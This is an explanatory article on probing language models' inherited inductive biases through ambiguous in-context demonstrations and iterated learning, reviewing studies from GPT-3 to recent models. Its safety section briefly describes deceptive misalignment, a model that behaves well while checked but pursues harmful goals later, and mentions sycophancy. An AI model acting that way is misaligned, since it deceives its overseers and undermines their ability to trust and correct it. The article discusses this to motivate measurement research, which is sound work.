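# In-context learning as a measure of inherited inductive biases in language models

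## What is an inductive bias, and why look for one with examples in a prompt?

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to the network. Researchers also use ICL to study the preferences a model acquired in training. They write examples that fit two or more rules equally well and treat the rule the model follows on new inputs as evidence of those preferences.

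*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case. A prompt contains some short reviews, each followed by a label. Every review labelled 1 praises a film, and every review labelled 0 complains about a restaurant. The prompt ends with a new review that praises a restaurant, and the model has to supply its label. The answer is 1 if the labels stand for sentiment and 0 if they stand for topic. The examples fit both rules, but OpenAI's GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment.

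Most of the vocabulary comes out of this one case. The worked examples in a prompt are its demonstrations, and their number is the number of "shots". Demonstrations are underspecified when two or more different rules explain them equally well. The praised restaurant is a disambiguating test item, a new input on which the competing rules give different answers. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer one generalisation over others that fit its evidence equally well. A probe is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule that measures such a bias from a model's behaviour. (Elsewhere in the field "probe" often means a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, which is a different tool.)

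Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, imagine telling two learners that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asking what else might be. One guesses "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line. The other guesses "3,4 -> 3", because it shares more characters with the original. Neither has made a mistake, and without some such bias a learner could not get from a few examples to any prediction. As Si and colleagues point out, ICL succeeds only if the model's bias happens to suit the task, or if something else in the prompt, such as an instruction, supplies a suitable one. They attributed this to the short prompts of the time, which held perhaps 16 demonstrations. Prompts have since grown much longer, but length alone doesn't help, because ten thousand reviews that always pair praise with films leave the same ambiguity between sentiment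 and topic as sixteen do.

### Why the preference matters for safety

Training data leave the same kind of gap as the review prompt, on a far larger scale. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that training data determine a model's behaviour only on the inputs they contain, because infinitely many functions match those data but differ on other inputs. Which function the model learns depends on its inductive biases, which come from choices such as the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network) and the order of the data. On this account, the biases determine what the model does when deployment brings inputs unlike the training data.

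Some biases favour robust concepts, and others favour fragile shortcuts or sycophancy. The worst case on AISI's list is deceptive misalignment, in which a model is indistinguishable from a well-behaved one during training but pursues harmful goals afterwards. As with the reviews, the rules "be honest" and "be honest while someone is checking" give the same answer on every training example that someone checks.

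Film reviews are very different from the question about honesty, so a probe could measure a preference between features of a text very well and still be useless for answering that question.

### Where a model's biases can come from

Developers build an assistant in stages, and a bias can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose developers published every stage. The initial pretraining of its larger version covered about 5.5 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant.

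Before any post-training, the Olmo team trained its base model on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, deliberately including instruction data and written-out reasoning. A bias in such a base model therefore need not come from ordinary web text.

Post-training consists of the later training stages that turn a base model into an assistant. A model post-trained to follow instructions is called an instruction-tuned model. Ettinger and colleagues post-trained Olmo 3 on example responses, then on preferences, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts.

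Preference data are records of which of two or more responses a person or a model judged better. They reflect the judges' habits, so if the judges like long answers, the data will favor long answers. A reward model learns from these records to score responses, and developers use its scores to train other models. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs, as the Olmo team did in their preference stage. According to AISI, most AI companies try to keep their models safe by fine-tuning them on human preferences, so the judges' quirks could reach most assistants.

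Fine-tuning is any further training that changes a model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is fine-tuning on example responses. Developers fine-tune models during post-training, and customers or researchers may do it again later for their own purposes.

In-context learning (ICL) doesn't change the model's weights, so the model adapts only while the examples, called demonstrations, are in the prompt. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines it for tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. The model receives the demonstrations and the new question as one text and scores each candidate answer, and the answer with the highest score is chosen.

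ICL is attractive for measuring inductive bias because underspecified demonstrations favour neither rule, so any preference the model shows must come from somewhere else. It may come from the wording, format or order of the prompt, which would confound the measurement. Or it may be an inherited bias, meaning an inductive bias that comes from the model's earlier training rather than from the prompt. Models do seem to inherit biases, since Griffiths and colleagues conclude that pretrained networks can have an entirely different set of inductive biases from networks trained from scratch.

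### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule gives a way to write down what the model brings and what the prompt adds. For a hypothesis h (a rule such as "the label is the sentiment") and data D (the demonstrations),

p(h | D) ∝ p(D | h) p(h).

The prior, p(h), is the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the examples. The likelihood, p(D | h), is the probability of the examples if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior, p(h | D), which is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis after seeing the examples.

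Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner gives sentiment a prior of 0.6 and topic a prior of 0.1, with the rest spread over rules that the reviews exclude. Both remaining rules explain the labels equally well, so the likelihoods cancel and the odds stay at 6 to 1 for sentiment, however many such reviews the learner sees. A positive restaurant review labeled 0 would change the odds. If the learner allows for one wrong label in twenty, that example is 19 times as probable under topic as under sentiment, so the odds become 19 to 6 for topic. Underspecified demonstrations leave out this kind of evidence, so the learner's preference between the two rules still reflects its prior.

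To read ICL this way is to say that a model reading a prompt behaves as if it were updating a prior that its training had put there. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits the idea to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their account every pretraining document comes from a hidden "concept", for example the encyclopaedia biography, which tends to move from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. Give it "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", and the same skill picks out the link from name to nationality. Its prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by its posterior:

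p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

As examples accumulate, the concept they share gets more weight. Xie and colleagues proved this for an idealised setting. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, a simple process in which an unseen state changes step by step and emits a token at each step. The language model reproduces its pretraining distribution exactly, and the concept behind the prompt is one of those in the pretraining family. Even in this setting, prompts differ from the pretraining text, since a biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof holds if each example provides more information for distinguishing the right concept from its rivals than is lost through the unnatural transitions between examples.

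The ambiguous reviews deliberately violate that condition. Their labels don't distinguish sentiment from topic, so adding more of them cannot remove the prior's influence. In this framework, however, the reviews themselves count as evidence, along with the labels. If a mixture of film and restaurant reviews appears more often in collections sorted by topic, the mixture already favours topic, and a probe will measure that effect together with the prior.

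A Stanford AI Lab post on the framework describes ICL as "locating" a concept the model already has. It cites a test of 12 models on 26 datasets in which random labels in the demonstrations barely hurt accuracy. This result is much easier to explain if the demonstrations merely identified a familiar task than if the models learned the task from the labels. But the post also reports that GPT-3 learned an arbitrary mapping in which sports were labeled as animals and vegetables as sports, which looks much less like retrieval. Whether real models contain anything that should be called a "prior" is disputed, but the formula is a useful way to organize these results either way.

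### Why not retrain the model?

Finding that a model favours sentiment does not explain why. The direct counterfactual test is to repeat the training with different data, change nothing else, and check whether the model still favours sentiment. Someone who suspects web pages with star ratings would remove those pages, train again, and run the probe on both models. If they suspected the preference data instead, they would repeat post-training with different judges.

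Xie and colleagues generated a small synthetic corpus and trained networks on it, then trained others on versions without the hidden-concept structure. They found that this structure was crucial for in-context learning to emerge.

Cost is the first obstacle to rerunning training at full scale. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. AISI notes that runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, so a careful experimenter would want several runs per change. Testing ten suspect data sources with three runs each would cost over $80 million at that rate. Testing changes to post-training would cost much less, since that stage took about 9 of the 56 days.

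That was a modest model with a settled training recipe. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models, out of roughly $5 billion on research and development compute. Much of the rest went to finding out what works, which an outsider without OpenAI's recipe would have to rediscover.

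Outsiders usually lack access to the weights, the training data or both, too. Many developers keep their weights closed, so outsiders can fine-tune the models only on the developer's terms. Open weights solve only part of the problem, because outsiders still can't remove a document from a training set they have never seen. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found training data and training compute among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index also changed many of its questions. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential developers of open models, averaged 30. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the most capable systems are also the least transparent.

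Prompting avoids most of this. Si and colleagues ran their GPT-3 experiments through OpenAI's paid API, with no access to weights or training data. However, they could not test how different training data would have changed the results. Prompting a finished model can show that it has a preference, but cannot by itself show which data produced that preference. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version narrows the search to a stage of training, and published intermediate checkpoints like Olmo 3's narrow it further.

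### What a probe might be measuring

Suppose a probe finds that a model follows sentiment rather than a competing feature nine times in ten. This result describes how the model learns from prompts, which is enough for someone who wants to write better prompts.

People often want to use the score to predict how the model's weights would respond to further training, but it measures a different kind of learning. The network learns from a prompt with its weights frozen, whereas in fine-tuning an optimiser changes them. Fine-tuning on the same reviews might therefore lead the model to rely on topic instead. The safety argument is mostly about learning that changes the weights.

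Labelled examples may not show how the model behaves with users, who seldom supply them. Users ask for advice, argue, and paste in drafts, and a preference that is obvious in a list of labelled reviews may have no recognisable counterpart in those conversations.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, give a reason to distinguish the effects of examples in a prompt from those of fine-tuning. They pushed models towards each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, by several methods, including eight examples in a prompt and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 50 examples. They then measured spillover, the change in one trait caused by inducing a different trait. These two methods did not always produce the same spillover, even in the same model. The study used prepared test questions, with another language model scoring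 the responses, and involved no real users.

Any such measurement should be reliable and have predictive validity. It is reliable to the extent that equivalent prompts give the same result. This is a concern because, as Dong and colleagues note, ICL is sensitive to the template and to the choice and order of demonstrations. Predictive validity is how well the measurement forecasts an outcome observed separately, such as the effect of fine-tuning or the behavior of a deployed assistant. A probe can be reliable without having predictive validity. For example, a model might classify by sentiment under every rewording of the prompt and still learn to classify by topic when fine-tuned.

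## How do ambiguous examples show which rule a model prefers?

To measure which rule a model prefers, Si and colleagues write each rule as a feature function, which takes a text and returns 0 or 1. For the film and restaurant reviews, h1 returns 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, while h2 returns 1 for a film and 0 for a restaurant. The demonstrations are reviews for which h1(x) = h2(x), and that shared value is the label. The test set consists of positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, for which h1(x) ≠ h2(x).

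Each test review goes into a prompt of its own, after the demonstrations, in a bare format that marks only the input and the label. The labels are the digits 0 and 1, which give no hint of either rule. The model's answer, f(x), is whichever digit it gives the higher probability. The score for a rule h is

h-accuracy = (1/|D_test|) Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)],

where |D_test| is the number of test items, the sum runs over all of them, and 1[...] equals 1 if the answer agrees with the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The name is a little unfortunate, since neither rule is the correct one. With two possible answers and two rules that always disagree, every answer agrees with exactly one rule, so h1-accuracy and h2-accuracy add up to 1. The difference between them is the feature bias.

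### Keeping other habits out of the score

A model may favour the most common label in the prompt, the last label, or the digit 1, regardless of what the reviews say. Si and colleagues therefore used eight demonstrations of each label and shuffled them. They also calibrated the labels with a 2021 method from Zhao and colleagues. The experimenter puts a meaningless input such as "N/A" after the demonstrations, measures how far the model leans towards one label, and corrects its other answers for that lean.

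The test set should also be balanced, with half positive restaurant reviews and half negative film reviews. A model that answers 1 to everything then agrees with sentiment on the restaurants and with topic on the films, so its h1-accuracy is 0.5. This keeps a bias toward one label from being mistaken for a preference between rules, although the bias can still hide such a preference. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is indifferent between the rules, guessing, or stuck on one label.

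Shuffling the demonstrations also keeps them in the same part of the prompt. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, found that moving the whole block to the end of the user's message changed over 30% of predictions on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy.

### How precise is the score?

Suppose a model follows sentiment on 82 of 100 test items. Its h1-accuracy is 0.82, its h2-accuracy is 0.18, and the difference is 0.64. The standard error of the h1-accuracy is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100), or about 0.038, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.90, well above 0.5.

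The calculation assumes 100 independent answers, though, and answers to the same set of demonstrations aren't independent. If one set contains unusually enthusiastic film reviews, it may push every answer towards sentiment. Suppose that three sets of demonstrations, each with many test items, give h1-accuracies of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.70. The mean is still 0.82. But if the experimenter wants to generalise to other demonstrations, the sample is three sets, and the 95% interval (from a t-distribution) runs from about 0.54 to the maximum of 1. More test items per set would hardly narrow the interval, but thirty sets with the same spread would narrow it to about 0.78 to 0.86.

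Si and colleagues used 1,200 test items but only three sets of demonstrations, so their large differences deserve more trust than their small ones.

### What GPT-3 preferred

They ran the probe in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Both are now several generations old, so the results may not hold for current models.

The experiments covered four tasks, each with an intended rule and several alternatives. The intended rules were whether a review is positive, whether an online comment is toxic, whether one sentence entails another, and whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes. The alternatives included length, capital letters, final punctuation, the source of the text, and lexical overlap (whether all the words of one text also appear in the other). The table gives the h1-accuracy for the intended rule in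 percent, averaged over the alternatives.

| Intended rule | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Toxicity | 45.8 | 45.9 |
| Entailment | 31.9 | 66.1 |
| Yes/no answer | 38.2 | 73.4 |

Both models favoured sentiment. On the two tasks that involve pairs of texts, the base model leaned towards the alternative rules, while the tuned model leaned towards the intended one. Neither showed much preference on toxicity overall, although the base model followed capital letters rather than toxicity about two-thirds of the time.

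The averages hide large differences between pairs of features. When the choice was between sentiment and final punctuation, the base model followed sentiment 98.3% of the time. When the choice was between sentiment and topic, it followed sentiment only 56.1% of the time, which is close to indifference. Only the tuned model strongly preferred sentiment to topic, following it 92.4% of the time. Instruction tuning may explain this difference, but the two models also differ in their pretraining data, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

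Much of the base model's apparent preference for shallow features over entailment came from the genre of the text (government documents against fiction or telephone calls), which the model followed 88.5% of the time. It showed almost no preference between entailment and sentence length. Davinci may also have been unable to recognise entailment, and a model that can't detect one feature will appear to prefer the other. When Si and colleagues replaced half the demonstrations with ones that only entailment could explain, davinci followed entailment on just 53.2% of test items.

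### Trying to change the preference

That replacement was one of four attempts to steer the models. The others were label words that name the rule ("positive" and "negative" in place of 1 and 0), an instruction stating the rule, and a stock explanation after each demonstration. The next table shows the average effect in percentage points, first for steering towards the intended rule and then for steering towards an alternative. The first two columns exclude sentiment, where the models had almost no room to improve.

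| Change to the prompt | Intended rule, base | Intended rule, tuned | Alternative, base | Alternative, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting h-accuracy) | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating demonstrations | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had little effect on the base model, which had not been trained to follow them. For the tuned model, the result depended heavily on the feature. On the entailment data, label words raised its use of the government-or-fiction distinction from 28.7% to 95.5%, but lowered its use of lexical overlap from 39.2% to 36.0%. An instruction to use overlap also lowered its use of overlap.

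Disambiguating demonstrations differ from the other three because they are evidence against one of the rules. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write Bayes' rule in a form that shows why they are useful for measuring a bias:

log [p(h1 | D) / p(h2 | D)] = log [p(h1) / p(h2)] + log [p(D | h1) / p(D | h2)].

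The first term on the right is the preference the model started with, and counterexamples change only the second. If each counterexample carries the same weight, the number needed to flip the model shows how strong its starting preference was. (Flipped-label tests also set evidence against a prior.)

Adding counterexamples can separate biases that look alike on ambiguous prompts. Without them, the tuned model appeared to strongly prefer sentiment, following it over topic 92.4% of the time and over final punctuation 99.1% of the time. With eight counterexamples among the 16 demonstrations, its use of topic rose from 7.6% to 99.3%, while its use of punctuation rose only from 0.9% to 2.0%.

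For the learner described earlier, which allows for one wrong label in twenty, eight counterexamples multiply the odds against sentiment by 19⁸, or about 17 billion. GPT-3 is unlikely to have had a prior strong enough to outweigh that. More likely, it gave the counterexamples far less weight than this learner would, or it barely detected the punctuation. The second explanation remains possible because no intervention got the model to follow punctuation more than half the time.

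Inability is a less convincing explanation for the tuned model's low use of length. Eight counterexamples raised that use only from 1.4% to 23.9%, but the label words "short" and "long" raised it to 72.3%. The model could evidently tell short reviews from long ones well enough to do much better than it did with the counterexamples. A resistance test needs a result like this because a model that strongly prefers another rule could otherwise get the same score as one that can't detect the feature.

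### What newer models show

Some language models do use text length as a shortcut. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, gave Llama 3 8B and four other open models 16 correctly labelled demonstrations in which one class had the shortest texts and the other the longest. On two deliberately difficult sentence-pair datasets, accuracy fell on test items whose length didn't match their class. The effect generally appeared at around eight demonstrations and typically grew with more. This is compatible with GPT-3 ignoring length when the alternative was sentiment, because sentiment is easy to detect and models are more likely to use a shortcut when the intended rule is hard.

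Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested three models that take images, Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and a Claude model, in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*. In one task, a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and the model has to name a yellow cube. All three models moderately favoured shape over colour on average, and in the naming tasks this preference was stronger with photographs than with written descriptions. In text, they also favoured whichever feature the description mentioned first. This makes it harder to measure a bias with text alone, because ordinary English puts the colour first, as in "a red cube".

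More recent models still apply rules of their own when a prompt doesn't determine the answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example, although its prompts contained no demonstrations. They gave a person's ranking of single dishes and asked which of two pairs of dishes the person would prefer. On 60 comparisons that the ranking doesn't settle, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B almost never answered that they couldn't decide. They used a lexicographic rule, which picks the pair with the highest-ranked dish, and kept using it when the researchers rewrote the ranking as a short story about choosing a meal.

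Demonstrations can weaken a model's default answer without removing it. Vision-language models tend to report the usual number of legs when a picture shows an animal with an unusual number. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 16 demonstrations raised counting accuracy from 33.0% to 53.7%. The gain was about the same when the prompt also stated how many legs the animal typically has.

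### From ambiguous to clear examples

Si and colleagues kept the ambiguity fixed, whereas Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, reduced it by adding examples and gave the same test to people. Each sentence in their benchmark, AmbiBench, has two features that could determine its label. For instance, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place. The benchmark uses six features, grouped into three such pairs. The features in a pair vary separately from sentence to sentence, so a learner who sees enough labelled sentences can work out which one determines the label.

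In the main experiment, models and people labelled up to 20 sentences in a row and received the correct answer after each. Tamkin and colleagues compared them with an ideal Bayesian learner, which guesses until there are enough examples to identify the rule and makes no mistakes afterwards. The tuned text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, who may have tired over 20 sentences, but every model did much worse than the ideal learner.

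A smaller experiment with only two labelled sentences came closer to measuring a bias. One example of each class can't show which feature matters, and without an informative instruction, people and many models scored around 50%. But when the hidden rule was whether the sentence contained a negation, people scored 100%. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stood out to people but not to the models.

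They then fine-tuned the base model davinci on 272 sequences of ambiguous examples from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two, where it matched text-davinci-002. A control version, fine-tuned on similar sequences in which only one feature varied, did not improve at all. So training can teach a model to use disambiguating evidence in general, separately from any preference for a particular feature. Two models with the same prior could therefore need quite different numbers of counterexamples to change their answers, which limits what a resistance test can show when comparing models.

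### Copying an example or applying a rule

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model applies a rule or copies from an example, rather than which feature of a text it uses. Each prompt defines part of an invented language. In one, "big" adds the ending -or to a word, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. A demonstration turns "big one zud" into "zud-or-um", and the model must then convert "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the most similar example gives "wug-or-um".

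The score is the copied answer's share of the probability that the model gives to the two candidates:

P(copy) = p_copied / (p_copied + p_rule).

Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had at most 0.30, and three fell in between. Size did not determine the score, since Pythia-12B scored 0.80 and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.09. Unlike the film-review prompts, these contain enough information to identify the correct answer, so a high P(copy) is closer to a mistake than to a preference between equally good rules.

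Unusually, the researchers in this study could change the training data and run the probe again. They continued pretraining SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model that preferred copying, and replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents that define endings and then ask for combinations of them. Within 50 million tokens, P(copy) fell from 0.82 to nearly zero. The model kept copying when trained on the ordinary text alone. This is good evidence that training data can reverse the preference, at least when the new documents closely resemble the test. When the researchers trained larger models on the same documents, the improvement did not carry over to other tasks that involve combining rules.

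They also tracked OLMo-2-7B through pretraining by blocking its attention to particular words and observing how the answer changed. Somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens, the requested word ("many" in the example) began to affect the answer more than the ending in the nearest demonstration did. The model's accuracy at choosing among four candidate answers did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, so recording only the chosen answers would have missed the earlier change.

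### Rules nobody thought to test

The main weakness of all these probes is that the experimenter has to think of both rules in advance. Suppose a model labels reviews by whether they contain words like "great" and "awful". Those words agree with sentiment on nearly every test item, so the model gets high h1-accuracy without judging sentiment in any wider sense. The probe gives good evidence that the model isn't using final punctuation, the rival rule it tested, but it can't distinguish sentiment from other rules that usually give the same answers. Si and colleagues chose their features by hand, and suggest that clustering the data might turn up others. Tamkin and colleagues note that real ambiguity may span any number of tasks, even infinitely many.

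Allen and colleagues found something similar in another of their tasks. They showed models three objects of the same shape and colour, gave the objects a made-up name, and asked whether the name also applied to an object that matched only in shape or only in colour. When the objects were described in text, Claude and GPT-4o answered no in both cases. The models may have answered no by default when unsure, although the prompt invited a best guess, or they may have treated both the shape and the colour as necessary for the name. The study's main measure, the rate of shape matches minus the rate of colour matches, is zero for a model that requires both features and also for one that accepts either.

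Letting a model write its own answer can reveal behavior that a two-way score misses, because the score compares only two candidate answers. Pythia-1.4B had a P(copy) of 0.75, so it favored the copied form over the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let it answer freely, it produced the copied form on 19% of prompts and the correct form on 1%. Most of its other answers were words with only one ending or with some other combination of endings.

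*MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark of arithmetic with altered rules, offers a partial remedy. Models infer the altered rule from examples, and a checking program accepts an unexpected answer if it is consistent with the examples and the question, so models get credit for rules the experimenter did not intend. This check wouldn't help with the film reviews, because both possible labels already fit some reasonable rule. It can reveal unintended rules only if the probe allows a wider range of answers.

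A model's wrong answers sometimes show that the examples in a prompt also fit a rule the researchers did not intend. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name the maker of a product. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, the Dodge car from *The Blues Brothers*. The model answered "America". North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country, and the researchers had not intended the second reading. They knew to look for "country" only because they had read the wrong answers. They then examined components inside the network whose outputs translate into words describing a task. The ambiguous prompts tended to activate the components for "producer" less, and those for "country" more, than clear prompts did.

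## Can a model's prior be read out from its answers?

Experiments with underspecified demonstrations compare rules that the experimenter chose in advance, but a prior can cover a whole range of possibilities, such as every age a man might live to. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, try to recover the full distribution by using each of a model's answers to write the next prompt.

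In one task, researchers tell GPT-4 a man's current age and ask what age he will reach. If it answers 80, a program picks a random age between 1 and 80 and puts that age into a fresh prompt. GPT-4's new answer sets the range for the next random age, and so on. Only one number passes from each prompt to the next, so the starting age soon loses its influence, while GPT-4's expectations about lifespans affect every round. After enough rounds, the answers should follow its prior.

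The method comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to the learners' prior. Psychologists then ran such chains with people. When the task was to learn how one quantity depends on another, the chains reached a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relationship they started from.

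### Why the chain should settle on the prior

Consider a learner with two hypotheses, A and B, and a prior of 0.8 for A. It sees a single observation, which is 1 with probability 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B. By Bayes' rule, its posterior for A is 0.56/0.62, or 0.903, after a 1, and 0.24/0.38, or 0.632, after a 0. Suppose it answers by sampling from the posterior, so that after a 1 it answers A 90.3% of the time. The program then generates the next observation from whichever hypothesis the learner named. If the last answer was A, the probability that the next one is also A is

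0.7 × 0.903 + 0.3 × 0.632 = 0.822.

If the last answer was B, the probability that the next one is A is

0.3 × 0.903 + 0.7 × 0.632 = 0.713.

The long-run share of A, s, must satisfy s = 0.822s + 0.713(1 − s), so s = 0.80, which is the prior probability of A. The chain converges quickly here; even if it starts at B, the probability of A is 0.79 after two rounds.

The same argument works for any number of hypotheses. If the current answer h is a draw from the prior, the probability that the next answer is h′ is

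Σ_h p(h) Σ_d p(d | h) p(h′ | d) = Σ_d p(d) p(h′ | d) = p(h′),

so the next answer is a draw from the prior too. Statisticians call this alternation between sampling data and sampling hypotheses Gibbs sampling.

The proof works only if the learner samples its answers from its posterior and the program generates data the way the learner assumes. If GPT-4 assumes that people mostly ask about the life expectancy of older men, but the program picks ages uniformly, the chain will converge to a distribution other than GPT-4's prior.

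### What the chains found for GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4 at temperature 1, which samples from the model's unmodified output probabilities. They chose tasks on which psychologists had already used the method with people: judging the strength of causes, estimating how often a coin lands heads, and predicting six everyday quantities such as lifespans, film takings and cake baking times.

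For the everyday quantities, GPT-4's most common values matched those from human chains, though this was judged by eye because the human results were available only as graphs. The exception was the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate, apparently because they assume modern lifespans, and which GPT-4 predicted more realistically.

Zhu and Griffiths tested the causal prior more rigorously. In each round, they told GPT-4 how many of 16 DNA fragments had a gene switched on when a certain protein was absent, and how many of another 16 did when it was present. GPT-4 then estimated the strength of the protein and of the background causes. The researchers used the resulting prior in a Bayesian model to predict GPT-4's answers to separate causal questions. For proteins that switch genes on, the predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86, against 0.85 for a uniform prior. For proteins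 that switch genes off, the correlation was 0.79 with the elicited prior and 0.72 with the uniform prior, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller typical error (0.26 against 0.27). The elicited prior therefore explained GPT-4's judgements only a little better than assuming no preference.

They also used the method on questions that GPT-4 tends to avoid when asked directly. The median date was 2042 for the arrival of superhuman AI, and other chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These dates have no human prior to be compared with, and they depend on an assumption about the data. For superhuman AI, the program drew the arrival year of human-level AI uniformly from the years between 2024 and GPT-4's last answer.

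### When the model gives its best guess

Now suppose the learner with hypotheses A and B always names the likelier one. With a prior of 0.8, A is likelier after either observation, so every answer is A and the estimated prior is 1. With a prior of 0.6, the learner names A after a 1 and B after a 0, and in the long run it names each half the time. Any prior between 0.3 and 0.7 gives the same result, so the chain can't be used to distinguish these priors.

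Cui and Yu (2025) argue in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that something like this explains a strange finding about GPT-4. In the coin task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. Its chains ended mostly near 0% or 100% heads, as if it expected almost every coin to be completely biased. Human chains show a similar pattern.

Cui and Yu consider a model that has no prior about coins and copies the observed proportion. Given seven heads in ten flips, it predicts 70 in 100. The program then simulates ten flips with a 0.7 chance of heads. If eight land heads, the model next predicts 80. The proportion keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays. Copying doesn't change the expected proportion, so the share of chains that end at all heads equals the average starting proportion. Zhu and Griffiths had started their chains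 at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which average 0.5, so copying would also have produced clusters of roughly equal size at 0 and 1.

To address this, Cui and Yu propose starting the chains from different values and comparing where they end. The starting value's influence fades if the model samples from a posterior but persists if it copies. They ran the coin task on six models. GPT-4o-mini's results varied with the starting value much as they would if it were copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around one half from any start, which is a more believable prior for coins, and Llama 3.1 70B settled on low proportions.

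GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads from every start. Cui and Yu traced this to the model's tendency not to predict zero heads, which left all heads as the only place where a chain could get stuck. They do not think the result reflects a belief about coins. So a chain can pass the test and still give a false prior. The learner that always answers A would also pass. Dependence on the start is good evidence that a model isn't sampling from a posterior, but independence from the start is much weaker evidence that it is.

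The same doubt applies to lifespans. All six models converged to similar distributions from every starting age, which Cui and Yu interpret as stochastic decision-making. But a model that answered 80 for every man under 75 would also converge regardless of the starting age. Its chain would contain almost no early deaths, even if the model had learned accurately how common they are. The models were prompted for one number, the age the man "might reach", and a best guess is a reasonable answer.

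### Repeating the method on newer models

In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) applied the method to 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Grok-4.1-Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the Trust Game, player A sends some money to player B, the experimenter triples it, and B decides how much to return. The model saw five such exchanges and predicted what fraction B would return next time. The researchers used its prediction to generate the next five exchanges. For each model, they ran 270 chains of 30 rounds, starting from nine fractions. A standard convergence check suggested that the chains typically settled within 20 rounds.

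People in these games return 37.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1's distribution came closest to the human one. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns, while Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B produced distributions with two peaks.

Yan and colleagues describe each answer as an estimate of the posterior mean, but the proof requires a sample from the posterior. Suppose a Bayesian learner in their game has a beta prior, as they assume, with the human mean and standard deviation. If it always reports its posterior mean, the chain settles on the right average, 37.2%, but with a standard deviation of about 7.8 points instead of 11.4. The chain would still converge from all nine starting points, so neither the convergence check nor Cui and Yu's remedy would reveal the problem. The averages in this study are therefore more trustworthy than the standard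 deviations.

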